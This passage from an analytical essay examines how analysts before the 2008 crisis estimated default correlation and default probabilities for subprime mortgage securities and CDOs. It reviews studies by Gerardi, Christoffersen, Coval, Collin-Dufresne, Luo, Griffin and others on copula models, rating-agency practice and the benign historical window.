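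The second dataset held Massachusetts property records from 1990 onwards, collected by the Warren Group. These follow an owner from purchase until sale or foreclosure, so refinancing doesn't count as a success. They also cover the price fall of the early 1990s. Such records were public, but the industry doesn't seem to have used them much. Gerardi and colleagues estimated the same model on data from three periods and compared its predictions with actual foreclosures among subprime buyers by the end of 2007.

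| Period of the data | Includes a price fall | Foreclosure risk of subprime buyers relative to others | Share of foreclosures predicted, 2004 buyers | Share predicted, 2005 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 2004 | Yes | 3.4 times | A little over half | One-third |
| 2000 to 2004 | No | 5.5 times | Almost 85% | 63% |
| 1990 to 2007, with hindsight | Yes | 7.3 times | About 120% | Slightly under 100% |

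The period that included a price fall produced the worse forecast, although one would expect it to produce the better one. Few people in the early 1990s had bought homes with subprime loans, so the model reflected how other borrowers behave when prices fall and underestimated the extra risk of subprime buyers. The data from 2000 to 2004 contained more subprime buyers but almost no one who owed more than their home was worth. The forecast depended on how subprime buyers behave when prices fall, and no records available in 2005 included many of them in that situation.

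The boom-only model did as well as it did because of its mathematical form. In the data, foreclosures became less common as owners' equity, the home's value minus the debt, increased. The model represents this relationship as a particular kind of curve, and when Gerardi and colleagues extended the curve to negative equity, it came close to what happened. They acknowledge that a straight-line model could not have done this. Souleles objected that an analyst in 2005 could not have known which form would work. The objection is fair, since it took later data to confirm the choice.

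Gerardi and colleagues conclude that records from a place like Massachusetts would have allowed "significantly more precise estimates". Their results only partly support this. Following owners instead of loans probably helped, but adding data from the earlier price fall made the forecast worse. An analyst who used data going back to 1990 would have predicted only a third of the foreclosures among 2005 buyers, even with perfect knowledge of future prices.

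Comparing cities was a simpler way to estimate how sensitive delinquency was to house prices. In April 2006, Bank C compared cities by how much prices had risen since borrowers took out their loans. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6 percent, 20 percent of the loans were delinquent, compared with 2 percent in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88 percent. Gerardi and colleagues extended the bank's estimated relationship to a 20 percent price fall, close to the fall that followed, and got a delinquency rate of 35 percent and losses of 4 percent by May 2008. The actual figures for a comparable set of securities were 39 and 4.27 percent. Part of this accuracy may be luck, but it shows that analysts could use a record without a national price fall to estimate how strongly borrowers respond to prices.

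### The probability of a fall

Most of the banks whose reports Gerardi and colleagues read seem to have understood this. Bank B set out five scenarios in a report of 15 August 2005 and gave each a probability. The growth rates in the scenarios appear to be annual.

| Scenario | House-price growth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | 8% | 15% |
| Base | Slows to 5% by the end of 2005 | 50% |
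| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then 5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then 5% | 5% |

Bank B was probably Lehman Brothers. Lehman was one of the five banks, and according to Econlib (2013), a later paper that shares two authors with this one includes a table of Lehman's 2005 forecasts for subprime bonds.

In the meltdown scenario, house prices fall by about 14 percent over three years, and the bank expected a typical deal to lose 17.1 percent of its principal. House prices actually fell slightly faster, and by 2008, market prices implied losses of 17 to 22 percent on similar deals. The bank had estimated the effect of a fall in house prices very well, but it gave the scenario a 5 percent chance and did not discuss the consequences.

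S&P was the exception. In September 2005 it tested a price fall of 30 percent for half of a pool and 10 percent for the other half, and predicted losses of 5.8 percent, with no defaults or downgrades among investment-grade securities. Bank A ran the same scenario and got more than twice the loss. Deborah Lucas, an economist who also commented on the paper, thought the agencies had more likely understood how prices affect single loans but mishandled the correlation between loans. Her explanation may be true of the ratings, but it can't explain the 5.8 percent. That figure is the expected loss on a whole pool after a given fall in prices, which correlation doesn't affect, so S&P must have underestimated how sensitive losses were to prices.

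Gerardi and colleagues argue that analysts could see the danger in the data but gave it too little probability. Foote, Gerardi and Willen take the same view in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, arguing that borrowers and investors acted rationally given beliefs about house prices that proved too optimistic. The alternative is that the data could not reveal the danger. Gerardi and colleagues are mostly right about how sensitive defaults were to house prices, since both datasets pointed to a sharp rise in defaults if prices fell, although they understated it, and several banks made good estimates.

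Thirty years of national house prices without a meltdown were too short a record to estimate the probability of one precisely. The record contains ten separate three-year periods. If the chance of a meltdown in each were 5 percent, a record without one would occur 60 percent of the time, and if the chance were 20 percent, it would still occur about 11 percent of the time. An analyst couldn't tell from the national record which figure was closer to the truth, especially since price changes persist from year to year, so the ten periods aren't fully independent. Other evidence did suggest a higher probability. Lucas argued that a record-breaking rise could well precede a record-breaking fall, and the economist Robert Hall pointed to the unprecedented level of prices relative to rents and incomes.

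Lucas also doubted that the banks' reports showed what investors believed. She noted that banks used research to sell securities, and that a report predicting a crash would have amounted to advice not to buy them. She thought many investors knew about the risk and took it anyway. The reports can't show whether she was right, but anyone who read them would have seen the loss estimates.

A 5 percent chance of a meltdown was a substantial risk for a security that was supposed to be safe. According to Gerardi and colleagues, the bank's tables implied that a meltdown would cause widespread defaults even among investment-grade mortgage securities. If half of the securities of some grade default in a meltdown and none default otherwise, each has a 2.5 percent chance of default, and any two have a 1.25 percent chance of both defaulting. Their default correlation is then 0.49, compared with the 0.14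 that Moody's had used until that June.

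## Correlation inferred from credit default swaps, share prices and tranche prices

Historical records contained few defaults of rated securities and no national fall in house prices. Market prices seemed to avoid this problem because traders set them every day according to what they expected to happen. Li preferred prices to agency records partly because the agencies had reacted much more slowly than the market to the Asian crisis of the late 1990s. But a price also depends on how much payment investors demand for taking a risk, and after several calm years they may demand very little.

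### Three ways to use a price

An analyst can use a CDS spread to estimate one borrower's default probability. If the yearly spread only just pays for the seller's expected loss, then

yearly default rate = spread / (1 − recovery rate)

where the recovery rate is the share of the debt that lenders get back. A spread of 0.6 percent and a recovery rate of 40 percent give a default rate of 1 percent a year, or 4.9 percent over five years. Bond prices can serve the same purpose. The calculation covers one borrower at a time, so it reveals nothing about correlation.

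An analyst can estimate correlation by measuring how the prices for different borrowers move together. Christoffersen, Ericsson and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring Dynamic Default Dependence*, did this with daily CDS spreads from October 2004 to December 2007 for 61 American and 64 European companies. They converted each spread into a default rate and removed the part of each daily change that the company's own history would predict. For each day, they divided the average product of two companies' remaining changes by the average squared change. The result is close to 1 if all the companies moved together and close to 0 if they moved independently. Their correlation estimate is a weighted running average of these daily values. The weights they estimated for the American companies put about half of the total on the latest month of trading.

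The same method works with share prices. The Fitch analysts who wrote in GlobalCapital liked share prices partly because these come from liquid markets and allow a separate estimate for each pair of companies. Duellmann, Küll and Kunisch (2007), in *Estimating Asset Correlations From Stock Prices or Default Rates*, tried to explain why earlier researchers had estimated considerably higher asset correlations from share prices than from default rates.

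The correlation between two companies' spreads can be much higher than the correlation between their defaults. Suppose two companies both have a 0.5 percent default probability in half of all years and 1.5 percent in the other half, and their probabilities always change together. The correlation between the probabilities is 1. If nothing else links the companies, their default correlation is only 0.0025, because even in the worse years both will very rarely default. An analyst therefore needs a model to infer default correlation from spread correlation, and has to decide whether anything else links the companies, such as the failure of one damaging the other.

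The third method starts from the price of a tranche and works backwards:

1. The analyst takes each company's default probability from its CDS spread.
2. The analyst assumes that every pair of companies has the same asset correlation, ρ, and puts it into the normal copula model.
3. The model gives the yearly fee that would cover the tranche's expected loss.
4. The analyst adjusts ρ until this fee equals the one in the market. That value of ρ is the tranche's implied correlation.

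For a pool of 125 companies, the assumption in the second step replaces 7,750 pairwise correlations with a single number (Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti, 2009, *Credit Models and the Crisis*). Traders usually quoted a version of this number called base correlation. To find it for the tranche that bears losses between 3 and 7 percent of the pool, an analyst treats that tranche as the difference between a 0 to 7 percent tranche and a 0 to 3 percent tranche, and gives each of those two its own ρ. Investors trade the 0 to 3 percent tranche, but the 0 to 7 percent tranche is imaginary.

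Christoffersen and colleagues calculated base correlations for the CDX, an index of CDS on 125 American companies. The base correlation averaged 0.14 for losses up to 3 percent, 0.29 up to 7 percent, 0.37 up to 10 percent, 0.48 up to 15 percent and 0.71 up to 30 percent. A single pool can't have five different values of ρ, so either the model was wrong or its other inputs were. Christoffersen and colleagues note that errors in the default probabilities could produce this pattern even if the copula were correct. Brigo and colleagues object more strongly that base correlation uses two incompatible models to price one tranche, and that it occasionally produces negative losses, which would require defaults to be reversed.

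### The source of Li's correlation

*Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009), a Wired article, made Li's paper famous outside finance. Salmon writes that Li's breakthrough was to estimate default correlation from historical CDS prices instead of actual defaults. CDS had existed for less than a decade, and house prices had soared during that time, so the estimated correlations were very low. Salmon argues that banks then used them to price hundreds of billions of dollars of mortgage CDOs.

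Li's paper doesn't contain this method. Li builds a curve of default probabilities for each borrower from bond prices or from asset swap spreads, which express a bond's extra yield over a floating interest rate. He says these curves alone can't determine how borrowers default together, because many joint distributions fit them. To choose one, he uses the normal copula and sets its correlation equal to the asset correlation in CreditMetrics, an existing system for measuring the credit risk of portfolios. Li treats credit default swaps as products to value and never estimates a correlation from their prices.

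CreditMetrics seems to have taken its correlations from share prices. CreditMetrics Monitor's *Errata to the CreditMetrics—Technical Document* (1998) describes a company by its participation in several industries and uses an index for each industry to account for movements in the company's shares. The correlation between two companies follows from the correlations between the indices. In a simplified example, if each company's shares have a correlation of 0.6 with its industry index, and the two indices have a correlation of 0.7, the correlation between the companies is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.25.

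Li's examples calculate a price from a given correlation. One contract pays $1 if any of five companies defaults within two years, and each company has a default rate of 10 percent a year. The contract is worth 58 cents if the companies default independently and 16 cents if they always default together. Traders later reversed this kind of calculation to infer a correlation from a price.

Salmon's claim comes closest to the truth for CDOs built from CDS on companies. Analysts used CDS spreads to price these CDOs, but mainly to estimate default probabilities. According to Christoffersen and colleagues, analysts mostly inferred the correlation from CDO prices. The history of those prices was even shorter than Salmon suggests, because CDS indices and their tranches hardly traded before 2004.

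The claim fits mortgage CDOs badly. CDS on mortgage securities got standard terms only in June 2005, about a year before house prices began to fall, so there was almost no price history for estimating a correlation. Moody's instead estimated its correlations for these deals from rating changes. Brigo and colleagues add that banks typically valued CDOs that held actual loans or bonds with very simple assumptions, often a single default rate for the whole pool.

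Salmon was right, however, that the correlations for mortgage securities came from years when house prices had only risen. The rating changes that Moody's used had the same weakness.

### The reward for risk

Sellers of insurance against rare disasters usually charge more than the expected loss, because they would have to pay out when money is scarce. If a contract has a 1 percent chance of paying $100, the expected loss is $1, but a seller may ask for $2. An analyst who treats the full $2 as expected loss will conclude that the chance is 2 percent.

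The same thing happens with correlation. Raising ρ from 0.20 to 0.30 nearly triples the chance of default for Heitfield's tranche with an attachment point of 18 percent. Suppose investors believe that ρ is 0.20 but ask for nearly three times the expected loss. Working backwards from their price, with the loans' default probability held at 10 percent, gives an implied correlation of 0.30. If investors later become more confident and ask only for the expected loss, the implied correlation drops to 0.20, although nothing about the borrowers has changed.

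In practice, the borrowers' default probabilities also come from prices, which include a reward for risk as well. Some researchers have tried to isolate the reward for correlation risk by comparing correlations from CDS spreads with those from tranches. Christoffersen and colleagues doubt that this works, because the result depends on which tranche the researcher chooses and CDS spreads may already include some of the same reward. They add that tranche prices also reflect how easily investors can trade the tranche and how many want it.

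An increase in implied correlation can therefore mean that investors expect more joint defaults, that they are more afraid of them, or that buyers have left the market. The distinction may not matter to a trader who has to value a position today, but it matters a lot for estimating how often a senior tranche will default, because investors are likely to demand little compensation for risk in calm years, when the historical records also look reassuring.

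### How the estimates moved in 2005 and 2007

An early warning came in spring 2005, when rating agencies downgraded General Motors and Ford. CDS spreads rose for most of the companies Christoffersen and colleagues followed, as expected if investors feared more defaults. But base correlation fell, most sharply for the tranche that bears the first 3 percent of losses, while the correlations inferred from CDS spreads and share prices did not.

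The structure of that tranche helps explain this. With 125 companies of equal weight and a recovery rate of 40 percent, each default costs the pool about 0.5 percent, so seven defaults wipe out the tranche. Its holders fear a handful of separate failures more than a general collapse, and low correlation makes losses from such failures more likely. When they demanded higher fees after the downgrades, the correlation inferred from the model fell. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that investors may have overreacted and mispriced the tranche. In either case, a trader who had hedged one tranche with another, assuming constant correlation, could have lost money without any defaults in the pool.

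In the second half of 2007, the correlations implied by CDS spreads and tranche prices rose a lot in both Europe and America. Correlations from share prices rose less. Christoffersen and colleagues found that average correlations could rise or fall by 30 percent within a short time, and concluded that models with a constant correlation misprice CDOs.

They also emphasize how closely the different estimates moved together over the whole period. For American companies, the estimates from CDS spreads had a correlation of 0.68 with the base correlation of the 3 to 7 percent tranche. For European companies, the correlation was 0.85 with the base correlation of the 3 to 6 percent tranche. The estimates from share prices were less consistent, with a correlation of 0.44 to 0.70 with base correlations in America but less than 0.20 in Europe.

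The sources agreed less about the level of correlation. For the American companies, the average was 0.17 from CDS spreads and 0.28 from share prices, according to the paper's text (one of its tables swaps the labels). If these figures were used as ρ for Heitfield's tranche, its default probability would be about 0.5 percent with the lower figure and about 2.2 percent with the higher. Christoffersen and colleagues estimated how prices moved together using only companies that stayed in the index throughout, which leaves out any that defaulted or lost their investment-grade rating.

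### The dispute over senior tranches

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) argue in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* that the sellers of insurance on senior tranches charged too little for the danger of joint default. Of all securities with the same default probability, the one that defaults only in the worst economic conditions should be worth the least, because investors need money most then. A senior tranche on a very large pool comes close to being that security. Its credit rating, however, reflects only its probability of default or its expected loss, so investors who buy by rating will pay too much for it.

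Coval and colleagues tested this on the CDX from September 2004 to September 2007. They used five-year options on the S&P 500 share index to work out what investors would pay for a dollar in each possible state of the stock market. They then modelled how many companies would default in each state, and adjusted the model to match the spread on the whole CDX. They valued each tranche by combining its payments in each state with the prices from the options. They concluded that an investor in an AAA-rated tranche could have earned four to five times as much extra yield by taking similar risks in the options market. Senior tranches still looked too expensive when the researchers ruled out five-year stock market falls of more than 60 percent.

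Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2012), in *On the Relative Pricing of Long-Maturity Index Options and Collateralized Debt Obligations*, found little mispricing before the crisis. They objected that Coval and colleagues had matched only the five-year CDX spread. A model in which company values change only gradually implies almost no defaults in the first year or two, but one-year insurance on the index cost 0.14 percent a year. To match the spreads at shorter maturities as well, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues allowed individual companies to collapse suddenly. This made more of the default risk specific to each company, so fewer of the expected losses reached the senior tranches.

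The table compares average yearly fees on five-year tranches before the crisis, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The two right-hand columns come from the model of Collin-Dufresne and colleagues.

| Losses covered | Market | Coval and colleagues | Without sudden collapses | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3% | 1,496 | 914 | 659 | 1,495 |
| 3 to 7% | 117 | 267 | 223 | 78 |
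| 7 to 10% | 28 | 150 | 133 | 26 |
| 10 to 15% | 14 | 87 | 89 | 18 |
| 15 to 30% | 7 | 28 | 42 | 12 |
| 30 to 100% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Without sudden collapses, the model gives nearly the same fee for the 10 to 15 percent tranche as the model of Coval and colleagues. The dispute is therefore mostly about correlation, meaning how much of its default risk each company shares with the market.

Collin-Dufresne and colleagues also doubt the explanation that investors naively relied on ratings. Hedge funds and large banks dominated this market and also traded options. If Coval and colleagues were right, the riskiest tranche would also have paid far too much, and competition among these traders should have reduced the excess.

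Collin-Dufresne and colleagues have the better case on relative prices, since their model fits spreads at every maturity and most tranche prices. But it assumes that short-term spreads mainly reflect the risk of single companies failing suddenly. If part of those spreads compensates investors for something else, such as the difficulty of trading the contracts, the model makes senior tranches look safer than they were.

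Even if the two markets agreed, both could have underestimated the chance of a crash. The options that Collin-Dufresne and colleagues used covered falls in the index of up to about half. The tranche from 30 to 100 percent pays out only in a much worse disaster, in which at least 63 of the 125 companies default, assuming a recovery rate of 40 percent. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues therefore added a possible stock market crash of 87 percent to their model. They chose its probability to match the price of that tranche, so the match in the bottom row of the table does not test the model. The probability was close to zero before the crisis, apart from a brief spike in May 2005, and rose to about 1 percent a year during it. These figures include the reward for risk, and they show how investors' prices changed but not whether the earlier prices were reasonable. Neither paper tested tranches of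 mortgage securities, for which investors had less data and relied more on ratings.

### The modellers' defence

Brigo and colleagues, two of whom worked at banks, wrote their paper partly to answer Salmon and other journalists. They reject the idea that mathematicians in finance had naively trusted the copula. In 2006 they had published their own warning about implied correlation, and that year practitioners held a conference in London called "Credit Correlation: Life after Copulas". Their alternative models, also published before the crisis, gave a noticeable probability to many companies defaulting together. Salmon, too, reports that the Stanford economist Darrell Duffie repeatedly told banks that the copula was unsuitable for valuation or risk management.

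Some people had also noticed that the window was benign. Brigo and colleagues cite an April 2007 report on another product built from CDS indices, in which Fitch warned that the previous ten years "by no means marked a high investment grade stress".

Banks kept the copula for practical reasons, according to Brigo and colleagues. The better models described a pool's total loss but not the individual companies in it, so traders could not use them to hedge against a single company's default. Replacing a model also meant rebuilding the computer systems around it. These reasons don't justify relying on the copula to judge how safe a senior tranche was. The warnings show that specialists understood the model's flaws, but the people who bought or approved the securities may not have.

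For mortgage securities, Brigo and colleagues argue that the main problem was the data, not the model. Fraud sometimes distorted the loan records, and they had seen the sale documents for one huge pool in which more than 2 percent of the properties were of unknown type. A more sophisticated copula would not have corrected such records or made up for the lack of data from a national fall in house prices.

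## The losses after 2006 and how much correlation error explains

The failures of highly rated mortgage securities from 2007 onwards were not enough to show why the ratings were wrong. Rating agencies may have assumed too low a default correlation or too low a default probability, or they may have given ratings that their own models did not support. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by studying simulated and actual deals.

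### The size of the losses

According to Heitfield, S&P originally gave AAA ratings to $2.5 trillion of the American RMBS issued from 2005 to 2007, and by 2009 it had downgraded $660 billion of that, or 27 percent. With ABS CDOs and a smaller group of similar investment vehicles included, the figures rise to $1 trillion of $2.9 trillion, so S&P must have downgraded most of the AAA securities in the added groups.

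Investors in a downgraded security may still be paid in full. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, estimates lost principal instead. It covers 727 publicly traded ABS CDOs that banks issued between 1999 and 2007, totaling $641 billion, and projects write-downs of $420 billion, or 65 percent. By March 2011, 71 percent of those write-downs had already happened, so the total depends only partly on forecasts.

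CDO deals from 1999 to 2003 lost between 20 and 29 percent, those from 2004 lost 44 percent, and those from 2007 lost 84 percent. On average, senior AAA tranches lost 55 percent, junior AAA tranches lost 80 percent, and tranches at each lower rating lost more than 90 percent. The AAA tranches of CDOs thus seem to have done far worse than the AAA tranches of the mortgage pools.

### Errors in the average and errors in dependence

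Suppose an analyst gives each loan in a large pool a 5 percent default probability, and 15 percent of the loans default. The true default probability may have been 15 percent all along. Or 5 percent may be correct over the long run, and the common factor X may have taken a very bad value. In the one-factor model with a default probability of 5 percent, the chance of a default rate above 15 percent is about 0.2 percent if ρ is 0.05 and about 5 percent if ρ is 0.20. An analyst who had used 0.05 might conclude that ρ was too low, but a single episode provides only one value of X, which isn't enough to tell whether that conclusion is right.

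The two errors are even harder to separate when the average default rate is itself uncertain. Suppose loans default independently, but the analyst doesn't know whether they all have a 5 percent or a 15 percent chance of default and considers both equally likely. The chance that two given loans both default is half of 0.05² plus half of 0.15², or 1.25 percent, compared with 1 percent if the probability were known to be the average, 10 percent. The default correlation is then about 0.03. Even with this small correlation, the default rate of a very large pool will be close to either 5 or 15 percent and never close to the average. A mistake that applies to every loan therefore acts like a bad value of the common factor. Heitfield calls this model risk and notes that, like the risk from the common factor, it can't be diversified away.

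In principle, underestimating only the correlation gives the right average loss for the pool but the wrong split between tranches. If the estimated default probability is too low, lenders lose more than expected on average, and no tranche benefits. This difference becomes visible only over many periods or many unrelated pools, because in one national slump every tranche can lose heavily with either error.

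### The same pool under each error

A simulation avoids this problem because the researcher can change one assumption at a time. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years and would pay back half its value if it did. The default correlation, as they use the term, was 0.20 within each pool and zero between pools. Each pool had a junior tranche for the first 6 percent of losses, a middle tranche for losses from 6 to 12 percent, and a senior tranche for the rest. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided them at the same points to create a CDO of CDO tranches, or CDO-squared.

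They rated each tranche by comparing its simulated chance of loss with default rates that Fitch derived from the history of corporate bonds. The table shows the ratings without plus and minus signs.

| Tranche | Starting assumptions | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Default probability 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, middle | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC | CC |
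| CDO, senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A | BBB |
| CDO-squared, middle | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

For the ordinary CDO, doubling the default probability from 5 to 10 percent lowers the senior tranche's rating by as many letters as doubling the correlation. But it reduces the senior tranche's expected payoff by only 0.01 percent, compared with 8 percent for the middle tranche and 55 percent for the junior one. A higher correlation instead raises the junior tranche's expected payoff.

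The middle tranche of the CDO-squared is much more fragile. It loses about half of its expected payoff when the default probability doubles, and 25 percent when the correlation triples. A doubling of the default probability is a realistic error. Gerardi and colleagues fitted a model to earlier loans, and loans made in 2005 and 2006 defaulted about twice as often as it predicted. Some of that difference could be due to a bad draw of the common factor rather than a wrong estimate of the average default probability.

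The simulation treats mortgage pools as unrelated, so it leaves out the correlation error that mattered most for mortgage securities, because a national fall in house prices affects all pools at once. This is partly why the senior tranche of the CDO-squared keeps its AAA rating in the simulation even when the correlation within pools is 0.60.

### From mortgage pools to CDOs

The loss cushions that Cordell and colleagues report can be used to estimate how each error would have affected mortgage securities. In a typical subprime deal, the AAA bonds were safe until losses on the loans reached 23 percent, but the BBB bonds were worthless once losses reached 8 percent. In early 2007, most forecasts for subprime deals were between 3 and 5 percent. Losses only 1.5 to 2.5 times the forecast would therefore wipe out the BBB bonds and, if those bonds failed together, the CDOs that held them.

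The next table gives the chance that a very large pool loses more than 8 percent, calculated with the one-factor model. The calculation assumes, as Heitfield did, that lenders lose 45 cents on each dollar of a defaulted loan.

| Expected loss on the pool | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 12% |
| 6% | 17% | 26% |
| 8% | 46% | 41% |

If the expected loss is 4 percent, raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.20 increases the chance from 2 to 12 percent. Doubling the expected loss while leaving ρ at 0.05 increases it to 46 percent. For the BBB bonds, a plausible error in the expected loss distorts the estimated chance more than a large error in ρ.

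For a CDO made from these bonds, the correlation between the bonds matters more. If all the pools share the same X and have the same cushions, all the BBB bonds are wiped out together, and so is the AAA tranche of the CDO. Even with an expected loss of 4 percent and a ρ of 0.05, this tranche would have a 2 percent chance of losing everything, whereas Fitch put the ten-year default probability of an AAA company bond at 0.19 percent. The error in the average helps explain why the BBB bonds failed. An analyst could justify the CDO's AAA rating only by assuming that the bonds would mostly fail separately, so the error in dependence helps explain that rating.

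Cordell and colleagues call the assumption of low correlation between subprime bonds flawed because of how banks built the pools. They cite a study of mortgage bond ratings by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, which noted that the agencies gave better ratings to pools with loans from many regions. Banks therefore mixed regions within each pool, which made the pools much alike, and buying bonds from several of them added little variety. Bonds from a pool of Californian loans and a pool of north-eastern loans would have been more varied.

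CDOs also shared many of the same bonds. Banks placed 5,496 BBB subprime bonds into the 727 CDOs a total of 36,901 times, either by splitting a bond between deals or by using credit default swaps that referred to it. This turned $64 billion of bonds into $140 billion of CDO assets. A commercial database listed what each CDO held, so analysts could have seen this overlap without a record of past defaults. But the agencies rated one deal at a time, so they had little opportunity to notice it.

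### Changing the model

In *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, Luo, Tang and Wang (2009) tested whether a better model of default correlation would have produced smaller AAA tranches. They studied 279 CDOs issued between October 1997 and December 2004, of which 103 held asset-backed securities. The others held company bonds, company loans or tranches of other CDOs.

They compared two versions of a model that other researchers had estimated from company defaults. In the simpler version, companies default together only because of observable conditions, such as interest rates and share prices. The fuller version adds a hidden common factor that changes over time and affects every borrower. To be rated AAA, a tranche had to withstand the default of a certain share of the pool without a loss. They calculated this share for each deal under both versions. On average, the agency's figure was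 7 percentage points higher than the simpler version's and 12 points lower than the fuller version's.

One of the deals, Independence I, held commercial and residential mortgage securities, other asset-backed securities and CDO tranches. The agency's figure was 29.2 percent, compared with 25.3 percent without the hidden factor and 51.8 percent with it. By April 2009, Moody's and Fitch had cut Independence I's AAA tranche to junk.

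Luo and colleagues then sorted the 103 ABS CDOs by how far the agency's figure fell short of the fuller model's. By December 2008, none of the AAA tranches in the five deals with no shortfall had been downgraded, compared with 80 percent in the ten deals with the largest shortfalls. The model could therefore identify the safest and riskiest deals, but the shortfall explained only 5 percent of the variation in how many steps the ratings fell.

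Their figures for other kinds of CDO are a stronger reason to doubt that the model's form was the main problem. The average shortfall was 14 points for CDOs of company loans, 11 for CDOs of company bonds and 12 for ABS CDOs. If the missing hidden factor had been the main cause of the downgrades, all three groups should have had similar downgrade rates. But by December 2008, the agencies had downgraded AAA tranches in none of the 94 loan CDOs, 10 of the 65 bond CDOs and 54 of the 103 ABS CDOs. Luo and colleagues expected more downgrades among the loan and bond CDOs, and the recession was not over, so this comparison could have changed later.

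Because both versions of the model used the same pools, the comparison isolates the effect of the hidden factor. It can't reveal errors in the default probabilities, since both versions relied on the default rates reported for each deal, and it can't show how a model estimated from mortgage defaults would have performed. The sample also ends before the deals issued from 2005 to 2007, which account for 90 percent of the write-downs that Cordell and colleagues calculated. Luo and colleagues left these deals out because they lacked data on the hidden factor and thought irregular activity in those years might have distorted prices.

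*A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (Luo, Tang and Wang, 2016), a revision of the paper, estimated that a better correlation model and adequate data would have reduced the amount of AAA securities by 13 percent on average. It attributed the mispricing "partly, but not fully" to the model and the limited data. The published version, *Model specification and collateralized debt obligation (mis)pricing* (Luo, Tang and Wang, 2018), was more cautious. It used 237 CDOs and concluded that the choice of model had only "a modest quantitative effect" on the overall pricing errors. This conclusion concerns the form of the model, and an analyst could use the right form but still enter a correlation between subprime bonds that was much too low.

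### Ratings above the model's output

Agencies did not always follow their models. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used one agency's data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 to compare the share of each deal rated AAA with the share the agency's model would have allowed. The actual share was larger in 84 percent of the deals, and on average by 12.1 percentage points.

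The gap between the AAA share the model allowed and the share the agency accepted was widest in deals where the model allowed the least. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, the model allowed 42.6 percent to be AAA, and the agency accepted 69.4 percent. In the fifth with the highest results, there was almost no gap. Griffin and Tang found that experienced managers, insurance and other protections could not justify the larger tranches. Deals with larger gaps later had more downgrades.

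They also found that the agency applied a weaker standard than the one it published. Before April 2007, more than 90% of AAA tranches met only the AA default standard. If the agency had followed both its model and its published standard, the tranches it rated AAA would have been rated BBB on average.

The comparison takes the model's correlations as given, so a wrong correlation can't explain the gap. The study doesn't establish why the agency was more generous than the model. The agency may have wanted to keep its customers, or its analysts may have believed the model was too strict for unusual deals. The evidence favours the first explanation, because the adjustments brought very different deals close to the same AAA share and made the ratings less accurate.

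An extra 12 points of subordination would not have saved AAA investors in the latest CDOs. Suppose a deal loses 84 percent, the average for 2007. If the AAA tranches make up 75 percent of the deal, they lose 79 percent of their value. If they make up only 63 percent, they lose 75 percent. To protect AAA investors from such a loss, the agency would have had to deny the rating to almost the whole deal. Neither its own model nor the average result from Luo and colleagues' fuller model supported that.

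### Rating shopping and the sellers' own losses

Issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, so they could consult several agencies and hire only the most generous one, a practice known as rating shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, looked for signs of this in Moody's data on structured securities. They found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, especially if that agency was S&P.

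More than 80 percent of the tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, which limits how much of the collapse ratings shopping can explain. An issuer that got two ratings could still shop by leaving out the strictest of the three large agencies. Cordell and colleagues check this more directly for CDOs. Most of the AAA tranches in their data had ratings from Moody's and S&P, and these did not lose significantly more than tranches rated by all three agencies. Such comparisons can't reveal leniency that all the agencies shared.

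Benmelech and Dlugosz also blame statistical models that overlooked how the wider economy makes defaults correlated, but they call their evidence for this anecdotal. Their figures do show that the ABS CDOs they examined were concentrated in housing and in loans from two years. On average, residential mortgage securities made up 70 percent of these CDOs, and CDO tranches backed by housing made up another 19 percent. Mortgages made in 2005 and 2006 accounted for about three-quarters of the assets.

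Some analysts knew that their ratings were weak. Coval and colleagues quote an email from a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigation in which an analyst worried that the rating agency's model did not capture "half" of a deal's risk. But Griffin and Tang note that the SEC found only a few embarrassing messages among more than two million.

The banks' losses are evidence against the idea that they knowingly sold bad securities. After adjusting for the features of each deal, Cordell and colleagues found that the worst CDOs came from Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS. All four lost heavily on CDOs, often because they had kept the most senior tranches of their own deals. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, which were betting against subprime mortgages, ranked seventh and eleventh from the bottom among the 17 largest dealers, and their deals did not differ significantly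 from those of smaller dealers. Incentives could still have mattered within each bank, since managers earned bonuses on these deals well before the losses.

### The share due to the benign window

The clearest evidence that calm years led to bad inputs comes from a March 2007 conference call, which Coval and colleagues quote from an investor's account. Fitch's analysts said their subprime model assumed that house prices would keep rising by a low or middle single-digit percentage a year, as they had for fifty years. The investor's colleague asked what would happen if prices fell by 1 to 2 percent a year for an extended period. The analysts replied that the model would break down completely, and that the damage from a 2 percent fall might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

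Analysts at Lehman Brothers had seen a similar weakness in 2005. They judged that the cushions of new BBB subprime bonds were large enough only if house prices grew by between 5 and 8 percent a year, and that the bonds risked downgrades if growth slowed to 5 percent. Their analysis shows that assumptions from the boom affected the expected loss as well as the correlation. It does not support Cordell and colleagues' stronger inference that CDOs could have suffered catastrophic losses without any fall in house prices, because a risk of downgrades on the bonds is not the same as a loss of most of a CDO's principal.

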